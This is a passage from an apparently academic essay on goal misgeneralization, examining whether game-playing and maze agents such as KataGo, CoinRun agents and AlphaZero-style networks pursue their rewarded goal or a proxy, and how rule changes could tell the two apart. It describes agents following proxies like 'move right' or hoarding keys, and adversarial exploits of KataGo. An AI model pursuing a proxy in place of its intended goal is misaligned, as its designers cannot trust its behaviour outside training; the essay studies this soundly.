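These results fit a misjudgement well, because KataGo changed its move when the same trained network searched further ahead. They rule out a goal that makes KataGo indifferent to losing the ring, but not a goal of having safe groups. An agent with that second goal would also save the ring once its search found the capture.

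In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it could not find a winning move even with a billion. This is weak evidence for a proxy goal, because the adversary had also learned to set up captures that happen further ahead. In a sample of games, the capture came about 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win when KataGo used 1,600 visits, and about 8.4 moves after when it used ten million. A search that stops before the capture still relies on the network's forecasts, which are wrong about the ring of stones.

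### Separating safe groups from winning

The training of the ring adversary provides some evidence against a general preference for safe groups in KataGo. Partway through training, the adversary relied on leaving many of its own stones open to capture around a large KataGo group. This worked increasingly well against a strong version of KataGo but less well against an early, weak one. When far ahead, the weak version often made defensive captures that seemed unnecessary but happened to save the group. A preference for safer groups would therefore have helped the strong version. Instead, it left the group in danger, as a program with the goal of winning might if it misjudged the game as already won.

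The gift attack is also hard to explain by a preference for keeping stones safe, since KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. Wu found that the network's forecasts in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. The network receives information about the rule but appears not to use it here, which suggests another misjudgement. The same problem could mislead a tester who changes the win condition, because the network may not use the new rule.

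A more direct test would use positions where KataGo can win only by abandoning a large group. The win from abandoning the group and the loss from saving it should both be close enough for its search to find. A program with the goal of winning would abandon the group, while one with a stronger preference for safe groups would save it. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues report such a test. But ordinary Go often requires players to sacrifice stones, so a strong preference for safe groups is unlikely to have survived self-play. A misjudgement limited to rare positions could easily have survived.

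## Experiments that separate the rewarded object from its proxy

In KataGo's losses, a wrong goal and a wrong forecast would have produced the same moves. Experimenters who design their own levels can avoid this problem by training an agent in levels where the rewarded object and a proxy always occur together, then testing it in levels where it has to choose between them. Langosco and colleagues introduced this method for deep reinforcement learning, building on suggestions that Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett had posted online in 2019.

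### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a set of simple video games in which a program generates new levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. The agent starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always against the wall at the right end. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random place the agent could reach.

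The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. "Move right" had earned the same reward as "get the coin" in every training level. Procgen varied the obstacles between levels but not the coin's position, so the variety did not help.

The coin did attract the agents to some extent. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it somewhat less often.

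Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and a larger share improved them further. In those levels, an agent that only ran right could miss the reward, so training could favor going to the coin over running right.

Further tests separately examined the agent's policy network, which chooses actions, and its value network, which predicts future reward and guides the policy's training. The two networks share most of their layers. Langosco and colleagues compared the value network's predictions on 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

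They then let the agent walk through the end wall. The value network's prediction peaked just before the wall, so an agent that pursued high predictions would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The policy was following "move right", so someone who inferred the agent's goal from the value network's output alone would have been wrong.

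The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization and describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. But when the wall was permeable, the agent went straight past that location, which suggests it was not heading there.

### Two mazes and a surplus of keys

In the first of two maze experiments, a mouse earned a reward by reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the upper right corner. They also trained mice with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner, using a larger region in each successive training run. Mice trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent can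 therefore keep following a proxy even when the proxy regularly leads it slightly away from the reward during training.

In the second maze experiment, the mouse was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so its location could not serve as a proxy. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem). A reward for reaching yellow lines does not determine whether yellow gems or red lines should count, so whether this choice is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the agent was meant to collect lines.

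In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. Training levels have twice as many chests as keys, and test levels have twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys it already had, which appear in a corner of the screen.

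Keys in this game, like material in chess, are valuable only for what they make possible. An agent that grabbed every key did well in training because keys were always scarce. Grabbing material at every chance would work less well in chess self-play, because players often have to give up material to win.

Shah and colleagues, who proposed the term "goal misgeneralization", published their own examples in 2022. A forum post from that year, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, describes two of them. In Monster Gridworld, an agent scores by collecting apples while five monsters chase it, and each shield it holds can destroy one monster. Training runs are short and monsters are present for most of them, so shields matter about as much as apples. In longer test runs, the agent kept collecting shields after every monster was gone, so letting the game continue was enough to separate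 the goal from the proxy.

In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns rewards for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first it chopped whatever it could, but as training continued it learned to chop only when more than six trees remained. The post suggests, without testing the idea, that training may favour simple goals because more settings of a network's parameters produce them. This would not help much in predicting whether an agent learns to pursue winning or giving checkmate, because the two goals are about equally simple.

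### What changes between training and test

The CoinRun experiment moves only the coin and keeps the reward rule the same. The reward rule also stays the same in the first maze, where the test changes the position of the cheese, and in Keys and Chests, where it changes the numbers of keys and chests. "Varying the objective" would therefore be a misleading name for these experiments.

Experimenters can separate the coin from the wall in CoinRun because the game's rules don't require them to be together. In chess, however, no arrangement of pieces can separate checkmate from winning, because the rules define checkmate as a win.

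### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

An agent that misses the coin could also have lost its ability to play. Langosco and colleagues separate the two cases with a definition based on *agents* and *devices*, an idea from Orseau and colleagues (2018). An agent, in this sense, acts to achieve some goal. A device follows a fixed rule for responding to what it observes. For a path τ through the level, the definition compares two probabilities:

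p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and the second over possible devices d. In both, η is the prior probability of each candidate. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test while its paths are, on average, more probable under p_agt than under p_dev. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each goal R given the path τ is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

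Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20 × 20 grid, using paths generated by rule rather than by trained networks. The possible goals were to reach the rewarded square, wherever it was, or any particular accessible square. The devices could see only the type of cell directly ahead. The policy that walked to the goal's old position counted as an agent. Another policy, which had memorized one route and wandered at random until it crossed that route, had only a 0.0674 probability of being an agent rather than a device.

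The definition has limits that matter for board games. Langosco and colleagues point out that sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose, that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in large environments, and that systems with several agents do not fit naturally into the framework. The last limit applies to self-play, which always involves at least two players.

"Low reward" is also vague. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but not low reward. This matters in Keys and Chests because the same preference for keys can cause a small or a total loss of the reward from a chest. With their discount factor of 0.999, a fifty-step detour for useless keys reduces the reward from a later chest by only about 5%, whereas never opening the chest loses all of it.

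An agent that pursues a rule-bound proxy loses no reward in the ordinary game, so the proxy never meets the definition there, whatever threshold counts as low reward.

### What makes a test informative

An agent's choice in such a test is good evidence about its goal only if three conditions hold. The agent must be able to perceive the rewarded object, or whatever else separates the two goals. It must still be skilled in the changed environment. And the two goals must lead to different actions there.

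The main weakness of the CoinRun test is that it can't rule out a failure of perception. As Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that has only seen the coin beside a wall may not recognize it elsewhere, even when it is on the screen. Such an agent might run right even if its goal were the coin. The agents trained with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels show that this kind of network can learn to recognize the coin anywhere, but the other agents may not have learned to do so. The second maze is better in this respect because the mouse had already learned to find an object in random places.

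The skill condition is easier to check. An agent that avoids obstacles all the way to the wrong place has clearly kept its navigation skills. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of misgeneralization, which requires an agent to remain capable in new situations. It calls the underlying problem *goal-environment ambiguity*, meaning that two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it.

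Most of the evidence from earlier sections fails at least one condition.

| Evidence | Can the agent perceive the difference? | Does its skill survive? | Do the rival goals predict different actions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero's match wins | Yes | Yes | Not for winning and checkmate |
| Leela giving away pieces without changing the result | Yes | Yes | Yes, for winning and material |
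| Capture the Flag on new maps | Yes | Yes | Yes for flags and fixed locations, rarely for flags and match wins |
| KataGo losing ringed groups | The stones are in its input | No, it misjudges the group | No, if it misjudges the group under both goals |
| AlphaZero-style programs erring in Chomp | Yes | Doubtful | Unknown, as nobody named a rival goal |

Leela's sacrifices come closest to a moved coin, although the evidence for them is informal.

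KataGo's losses are well documented, but they are weak evidence about its goal. Its trouble with the superko rule also means that checking an agent's input is not enough to show that the agent perceives a difference.

### Why a proxy can survive rare separating levels

Self-play produces some positions that separate winning from a statistical proxy, so it matters how many of them an agent must encounter before training removes the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this question with two theorems and maze experiments.

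A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A level is *distinguishing* by an amount C if some policy that is best for the proxy earns a true reward more than C below the best possible. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets afterwards. In CoinRun, training with the coin in a fixed position gives an α of zero, and testing with the coin in random positions gives a β close to one.

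Their first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training never finds the exact maximum, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, one of those policies pursues the proxy perfectly and, after the shift, earns an average reward more than βC below the best possible.

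Suppose 1% of the training mazes separate the cheese from the corner. A mouse that always heads for the corner can lose at most 1 unit of reward in each of those mazes, or 0.01 on average across all the training mazes. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the maximum, it may stop with this policy. If 90% of later mazes then separate the two, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each, its average reward will be more than 0.72 below the best possible. The theorem proves only that such a policy can meet this stopping criterion. Whether training finds it depends on which patterns the network learns most easily.

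The second theorem is about a different training objective. A policy's *regret* in a level is the gap between the best possible reward and its own:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the highest expected reward any policy could get there and the expected reward the agent's policy gets. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent tries to minimize it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible average reward on every mix of the available levels. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary gives it mazes with the cheese far from the corner until ignoring the cheese no longer earns a high reward.

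This proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, that the adversary can find the worst levels, and that the reward is still correct in those levels. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst levels. It also weakens when agents see only part of the level.

The experiments used three games on 13 × 13 grids, two modelled on the mazes above and one on Keys and Chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100% for comparison. The table shows roughly how large the share of distinguishing levels had to be before ordinary training, on randomly generated levels, stopped producing agents that pursued the proxy.

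| Game | True goal | Proxy | Share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10% |

These shares amount to many mazes. Training in Cheese in the Corner used 256 new mazes for every 32,768 steps, or about 1.5 million over the 200 million steps. With α at 1%, the mouse would have met roughly 15,000 mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and it still learned to go to the corner.

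Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that the agents had kept their skill. Agents that did badly on the true goal still earned high rewards in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels, their scores on the proxy rose as their scores on the true goal fell.

Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the proxy goal after 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

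The regret-based methods store 4,096 levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them repeatedly. One of them, ACCEL, also makes small edits to these levels to produce similar ones. With α at 1%, all the regret-based methods avoided the proxy in Cheese in the Corner. When a separate algorithm supplied the best possible reward for each level, ACCEL avoided the proxy in all three games at every nonzero α tested.

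Without that help, the methods estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own best result on the level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely opens the few chests quickly by chance, so its best result understates what it could have achieved, and the estimated regret is too low.

Agents also learn a proxy more easily when it is conspicuous. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the cheese once and the dish six times in the agent's input to produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. When they encoded the dish only once, every method was fairly resistant to the proxy, even with few distinguishing levels. The thresholds in the table therefore apply only to these games, not to chess or Go. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement with only 2% distinguishing levels.

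Self-play is somewhere between ordinary training and minimax regret. Perfect play from a fixed starting position guarantees a certain result, so an opponent that pushes the agent below that result also increases the agent's regret. An opponent that could exploit any weakness would therefore find the positions where a statistical proxy loses games. But in self-play the opponent is a copy of the agent and tends to share its blind spots, as KataGo's long-standing trouble with rings shows.

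The theorems do not help with rule-bound proxies. In chess, for example, every legal position is non-distinguishing for winning and checkmate, so α is zero and a player whose goal is checkmate has no regret for an adversary to find.

### Later tests of the same kind

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, retrained the corner-seeking mouse as a baseline and report that it replicates the earlier result. To try to correct the mouse's behavior, they had GPT-4, a large language model, compare pairs of its paths through mazes with randomly placed cheese, then used GPT-4's preferences as a new reward for the last third of training.

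Training continued in the original mazes, with the cheese in a region around the upper right corner. The new reward improved the mouse's performance in random mazes for seven of the ten region sizes. It did not help when the cheese was always exactly in the corner. The new reward may well have been higher for reaching cheese than for reaching corners, but in those mazes the mouse always reached both at once, so the difference could not affect what it learned.

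Brown and Young (2026) ran a larger test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of one colour and shape, and trained many of them a second time on a different object. They then had 108 agents choose between the two objects in each of 276 possible pairs, with 100 trials per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

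The choices were consistent enough to treat as preferences. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with the difference between two scores determining the odds of choosing one object over the other. Under this model, an agent that prefers a cross to a ring by three to one, and a ring to a diamond by three to one, should prefer the cross to the diamond by nine to one. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of the rest. Training had not rewarded the agents for being consistent about pairs they had never seen.

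Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' mouse favoured colour when it chose the yellow gem over the red line. Both groups used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm, but their images, objects and mazes differed. The 89% result therefore doesn't establish that agents generally prefer colour. Brown and Young's finding on shape may not generalise either, because they trained only one agent for each combination of objects and used a single network design.

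They also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that the second object did not have. The Capture the Flag agents' internal reward for picking up the flag started high and later shrank, so they could have kept a preference for pickups that the early reward created. The maze results make this more plausible, but only a test on the Capture the Flag agents could confirm it.

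Preferences that follow from training history could in principle be predicted before any test. Brown and Young built a model that describes an agent's preferences with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. After they fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A similar model for a game program could provide evidence about each goal's prior probability, the part of Bayes' rule that ordinary play cannot change.

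### Proxies that nobody thought to separate

Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "move right", but it does not separate every pair of goals. Langosco and colleagues noticed that their agent might be heading for a tall, left-facing wall, and they ruled that out in a test with a permeable wall. "Move as far as possible from the start" still fits both tests as well as "move right" does. A tester could separate these two goals by starting the agent partway along the level, with more room on the left than on the right.

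An agent that passes the test by fetching the coin wherever it is might still be pursuing the coin, any small round object or the 10 points. A level with other round objects could rule out one of these goals. But moving the coin cannot separate the coin from the points, because reaching the coin in CoinRun earns the points in every layout. "Get the coin" is therefore a rule-bound proxy for "score points", and a tester can separate the two only with a coin that earns nothing.

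Automated search relies less on the tester's imagination. The adversary in minimax regret training searches for levels where the agent does badly, so nobody has to identify the proxy first. But the search can only make changes that the designers allow. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiments, ACCEL's edits to Cheese in the Corner could move walls and the mouse's starting position but not the cheese. When no training maze had the cheese outside the corner, the search could not create one, and the mouse learned the proxy. Once they allowed edits that moved the cheese, the same method prevented the mouse from learning the proxy, even when the original training set had no mazes with the cheese outside the corner.

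## Board games with a changed win condition

A tester can separate checkmate from winning only by changing the rule that makes checkmate a win. The win conditions of chess have changed before. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) write in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* that in shatranj, an early form of chess, a player could also win by stalemate or by capturing everything except the opposing king.

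The closest experiments tested trained networks on Hex with its win condition reversed and on a chess variant called Horde. Both measured how well skill carries over to a new game, and neither was designed to identify a goal.

### Hex and misère Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain of stones. Misère Hex keeps the same board, stones and legal moves, but a player who completes a chain loses. The rules of ordinary Hex make completing a chain a proxy for winning, and the misère rule puts the two goals in conflict.

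Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on ordinary Hex at five board sizes and on misère Hex at 11 × 11, for 20 hours each. They then tested the networks in each other's games without further training (zero-shot transfer). In each test, the transferred network played 300 games against a network trained on that game, and both sides used 800 search iterations per move.

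The transferred agents won no games when the win condition changed. All five ordinary networks scored 0% at misère Hex, and the misère network scored 0% at ordinary Hex on all five boards. An agent with a 1% chance of winning each game would have had about a 95% chance of winning at least one of 300 games.

Hex has no draws, because a full board always contains a chain for exactly one player. In misère Hex, the player who completes a chain loses. The five ordinary networks lost a total of 1,500 games of misère Hex, each by completing a chain.

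Every loser at misère Hex completes a chain, whatever it was trying to do, because a skilled opponent leaves it no other move. These agents' opponents had trained for 20 hours on the new rule, so the losses alone don't show that the agents wanted chains. Soemers and colleagues report only who won, not how long the games lasted. Game length would help here, since an agent that wants a chain should complete it early, while one that is trying to avoid it should hold out until few cells remain.

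The study also did not include an untrained network for comparison. If a network with random weights also scored 0%, the result would show only that the opponent was too strong for any network without the right training. Some of the study's other results suggest this is a serious possibility.

| Network trained on | Tested on | Main change | Games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hex, 11 × 11 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | Win condition | 0% |
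| Hex, 13 × 13 | Hex, 11 × 11 | Board size | 0% |
| Hex, 19 × 19 | Hex, 11 × 11 | Board size | 0% |
| Hex, 11 × 11 | Hex, 13 × 13 | Board size | 100% |
| Squava | Yavalath | Board shape | 2% |
| Diagonal Hex, 11 × 11 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | Win condition and which stones count as linked | 0% |

Squava and Yavalath have the same win condition, in which a line of four wins and a line of three loses. But a network transferred almost nothing from one game to the other. Scores near zero are therefore common in these experiments even when the goal stays the same.

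The results on the 19 × 19 board are more informative. Training is slower on a large board, so 20 hours produced a weak opponent there. Networks trained on smaller ordinary boards won at least 92% of their games against it. Networks trained on Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal links count, won between 9% and 28%. The misère network won none. It did worse than the Diagonal Hex networks, as we would expect if its training had taught it to avoid chains. The Diagonal Hex networks are an imperfect stand-in for an untrained network, since their training may have taught them something useful about ordinary Hex. There is no similar contrast in the other direction, because the Diagonal Hex networks also won no games of misère Hex.

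Even clear evidence that a network plays toward a loss under the changed rule would not identify its goal. Like AlphaZero's network, these networks have no input for the win condition, so they give the same output under either rule. Similarly, a person who mistakes misère Hex for ordinary Hex will build a chain because she wants to win.

Unlike the network, the search used the rules of the game being played, so it counted a completed chain in misère Hex as a loss. Like AlphaZero with an edited copy of the rules, the agent should build towards a chain until its search finds that it is about to complete one, which may be too late. With sixty cells empty, there are 60 × 59 = 3,540 ways to play the next two moves, so 800 iterations cannot examine them all.

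A smaller change to the win condition can lower a network's score much less. In Broken Line, players try to make a diagonal line of a given length. A network trained to make lines of five scored 50% when the game required six, and one trained on six scored 47% when five was enough. These scores evidently count a draw as half a win, since 47.17% of 300 games is 141.5, so many of the games may have been draws. But the small effect is not surprising, because a line of six contains a line of five, so similar moves are good under both rules for most of the game.

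### What further training changed

Soemers and colleagues then trained each transferred network for another 20 hours on its new game. Its opponent was again a network trained for 20 hours on that game alone.

| Network first trained on | Then trained and tested on | Won before further training | Won after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hex, 7 × 7 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 57% |
| Hex, 9 × 9 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 94% |
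| Hex, 11 × 11 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 98% |
| Hex, 13 × 13 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 57% |
| Hex, 19 × 19 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 3% |
| Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 45% |
| Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | Hex, 13 × 13 | 0% | 100% |
| Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | Hex, 19 × 19 | 0% | 22% |

The 11 × 11 network went from losing every game of misère Hex to winning nearly all of them. A plausible reason is that avoiding a chain takes much of the same knowledge as building one, such as which groups of stones the opponent can still cut apart. The transferred network had also trained twice as long in total, but that can't fully explain the result, because the misère network had the same advantage at ordinary 11 × 11 Hex and won only 45% of its games.

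If the network's knowledge of the board did survive, the original 0% came from rating positions by the old rule, not simply from a lack of capability. The agent would then have kept its skill, which is one condition for an informative test. The result still would not show what the network had been pursuing, because the extra 20 hours rewarded it for avoiding chains.

Further training brought the 19 × 19 network from 0% to 45% at ordinary Hex on the 11 × 11 board, but only to 3% at misère Hex, and the reason is unclear. A learned preference for chains may have been hard to remove, but the 11 × 11 network lost any such preference easily, and each figure comes from a single trained network. When Soemers and colleagues repeated the experiment and reset the networks' final layers before the extra training, the misère network's score on the 19 × 19 board rose from 22% to 84%. With one run of each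 kind, it is hard to know how much of that difference came from the reset.

### Chess against an army without a king

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White still wins by checkmate, as in ordinary chess, but Black wins by capturing every white piece.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, took a network that had learned only from ordinary chess and tested it on Horde. For comparison, they also tested it on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start but keeps the goal of ordinary chess. In each variant, the network played 500 games in a tournament against five engines set to low skill levels. It also played people and programs on the chess website Lichess.

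| Game | What changes | Tournament score | Lichess rating | Players rated lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard chess | Nothing | 61% | 1550 | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | Starting position | 36% | 1571 | 42.9% |
| Horde | White's army and Black's goal | 15% | 1178 | 8.4% |

New positions can hurt the network's play even when the goal stays the same. In Chess960, its tournament score fell from 61% to 36%, although its Lichess rating did not fall. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the shuffled start also handicaps people, because they rely on memorized openings, while engines search for good moves the same way in Chess960 as in standard chess.

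We cannot attribute the further fall in Horde to the new goal alone. Horde also fills the board with pawns, and the tournament used a different engine, Fairy-Stockfish, because ordinary Stockfish is built to look for checkmate. The network also made more illegal moves in Horde, about one in 25 attempts compared with about one in 1,250 in standard chess.

Only Black has a new goal in Horde, so comparing the two colours should help. The network won 31 of its 250 games as White and, by the win counts in Mészáros and colleagues' table, 45 of 250 as Black. They write that it won 76 as Black, but that is the total for both colours. They take the better result with Black as a sign that the network plays better with a new goal than with an unfamiliar army. But Black is the easier side to play. When the engines in the tournament played each other, Black won 61% of the games, or about 1.6 for every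 win by White. The network's ratio was about 1.5, so its results with Black are no better than we would expect from its results with White.

The 45 wins could come from a habit. Mészáros and colleagues report that the network as Black follows a strategy of capturing pieces. Taking an undefended pawn is usually a good move in ordinary chess, and a network that keeps doing so in Horde gets closer to capturing everything without taking the new win condition into account. Habits did survive in Chess960, where the network opened by advancing the queen's pawn or the c-pawn beside it two squares in 695 of 959 shuffled starting positions. Stockfish chose one of those two moves in only 267.

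Horde is therefore a poor test for a preference for material, because for Black that preference matches winning more closely than it does in ordinary chess, where a sacrifice can force mate. The tournament did not include a simple program that captured any undefended piece, which would have been a useful comparison. Positions where a capture loses would be even more useful, such as those where Black must stop a pawn from promoting instead of taking another.

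Horde does not directly test whether an agent has checkmate as a goal either. White has no king, so an agent playing Black cannot give checkmate and never has to choose between checkmate and winning. Misère Hex is a better test because the agent can still reach the old target, but doing so now loses the game. The equivalent in chess would be a variant in which giving checkmate loses.

It is also unclear how much this network can tell us about self-play, because it learned by imitation. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built its dataset from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. Training raised the probability that the network assigned to Stockfish's preferred move. The network never played a game during training, never received a reward for winning and uses no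 search. Any goal its play reflects came from copying an engine whose programmers specified its objective. Its results show how copied chess habits fare under a new rule, but a network trained by self-play might have learned different habits.

### The dilemma

Both experiments tested networks that had no way to find out what now counted as a win. A position without a white king looks strange, but nothing in it shows that Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. An agent that does not know it is playing misère Hex would build a chain whether its goal was to win or to complete a chain, so its moves are no evidence for either goal.

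Adding an input for the rule, say 0 for ordinary Hex and 1 for misère, doesn't help if every training game has the same rule, because the network can't learn what the input means. Training changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If the rule input is always 0, its weights stay at their random starting values, apart from any weight decay, and setting the input to 1 in the test adds noise. If ordinary Hex is instead coded as 1, the network could learn to rely on the input as a constant, and changing it to 0 would disturb the network in ways unrelated to misère Hex.

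The network has to see both win conditions in training, with different results attached to them. Suppose it trains on both ordinary and misère Hex and receives a reward for winning each. Completing a chain is now only a statistical proxy for winning. An agent that always builds chains loses its misère games, so training has a reason to remove that goal. The finished agent may well pass the test, and its success would be decent evidence that it pursues winning under the stated rule. That result would not be evidence about an agent that had only ever played ordinary Hex.

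Changing the win condition can show whether a network's goal was winning itself only if the network has a way to learn of the new rule. But a network that can interpret the new rule has usually trained on varied rules, so it is no longer the fixed-reward agent whose goal was in question.

### Agents that receive the rule

KataGo, whose network receives the current rules as input, is on the second side of this dilemma. Wang and colleagues describe how its training games varied in how they counted territory and in their rules on repetition and suicide. Komi, the bonus for the second player, also varied, with an average of 7 points and a standard deviation of 1. Wu added this variety mainly to make KataGo more useful for analysing amateur games, which people play under many rules.

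Komi is part of the win condition. If Black finishes seven points ahead on the board, Black wins when komi is 6.5 and loses when it is 7.5. A program that always trained with a komi of 6.5 could have the goal of finishing at least seven points ahead on the board when playing Black, and ordinary games would give no way to tell this goal from winning. KataGo's training varies komi, so a program with that goal would lose some games there, and the goal is only a statistical proxy for winning.

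The rules vary only within Wu's settings, and in every version the player with more points after komi wins. "Finish with more points than the opponent" therefore remains a rule-bound proxy for KataGo, and the network has no input for indicating that fewer points win. The network also may not use a rule it is given. In some positions, KataGo's forecasts ignored the superko rule.

DeepMind's 2021 XLand agents have much more varied goals. They move around simulated three-dimensional worlds, and each agent receives a description of its current goal along with what it sees. One game might require an agent to stand near a certain object, and another to keep an opponent away from one. An agent that always ran to the same kind of object would do badly in many of these games, so training discourages such fixed goals.

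Success on new XLand goals is evidence that an agent pursues the goal in its description, which is slightly different from pursuing the reward. If the description is always accurate in training, following it and seeking the reward lead to the same actions, so the agent's goal remains ambiguous, as it does when a single game has a fixed rule. The actions differ only when the description is wrong, and then the agent needs some other way to find out what earns the reward.

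A programmer could use written rules to tell an agent about a game it has never played. In *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2023) note that game descriptions written for people contain information about the task, and argue that this makes effective zero-shot transfer plausible. A language model might already understand the sentence "the player who completes a chain loses" from its training text. A programmer could reward it only for winning ordinary Hex and then give it that sentence. This partly avoids the dilemma, because the understanding would come from text and not from rewards under varied rules. But that text also contains many examples of people trying to win games, so a good result might come from those examples and not from the fixed reward.

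### Retraining AlphaZero for new rules

Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero to study nine changes to the rules of chess. They wanted to know what each variant would be like to play, so they trained a new network from scratch for each rule set, for a million steps. Because these networks had never played ordinary chess, their games cannot show what an AlphaZero trained on ordinary chess would do after a rule change.

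Only one of the nine changes, Stalemate=win, affected what counts as a win. The others concerned moves, such as banning castling or letting pawns move sideways. In Stalemate=win, a player who leaves the opponent with no legal move wins even if the opposing king is not in check. Tomašev and colleagues generated 10,000 games at one second per move, and stalemate ended 37.2% of the games that had a winner. They report that AlphaZero often chose stalemate when checkmate was also possible.

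This is good evidence that the network trained on that variant did not have checkmate as its terminal goal, since an agent with that goal would have given checkmate when it could. The changed training rule turned checkmate into a statistical proxy, and ordinary play under that rule was enough to expose it. But in Stalemate=win chess, a player wins exactly when the opponent has to move and has no legal move. Leaving the opponent without a legal move is therefore a new rule-bound proxy, and it fits every game as well as winning does.

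Another variant, Self-capture chess, lets players capture their own pieces, and it supports the earlier evidence about material. About 1% of AlphaZero's self-captures took its own queen, and most of these were unnecessary and came in winning positions. Like Leela, AlphaZero does not seem to avoid losing material once the result is safe.

Testing the ordinary AlphaZero would require putting its trained network into Stalemate=win without retraining it. As in misère Hex, the search would apply the new rule, but the network would still predict a draw in positions heading for stalemate.

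### The closest available experiment

A better experiment would teach a network what a changed rule means without changing that rule in the game being studied. None of the studies described here did this, but the methods of Soemers and colleagues would make it possible.

A programmer could train one network on the ordinary and misère forms of several small games, such as the stone game and some line-making games, with an input that shows which form is in play. The network would also train on 7 × 7 Hex, but only in its ordinary form. It could learn from the other games that the misère input reverses the result, but in every Hex game it trained on, the player who completed a chain would win. The programmer would then test the network on misère Hex, which it would not have played before.

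The positions should require almost no skill. Suppose ten cells are empty, one would complete the agent's chain, and the other nine are safe for now. The agent should choose without search, because even a short search would find the completed chain and score it as a loss under the rules. An agent that wants to win and understands the input should avoid the completing cell, one that wants a chain should take it, and one that chooses at random would take it one time in ten. The tester could tell the three apart from a few hundred such positions, but not from a win rate against a trained opponent.

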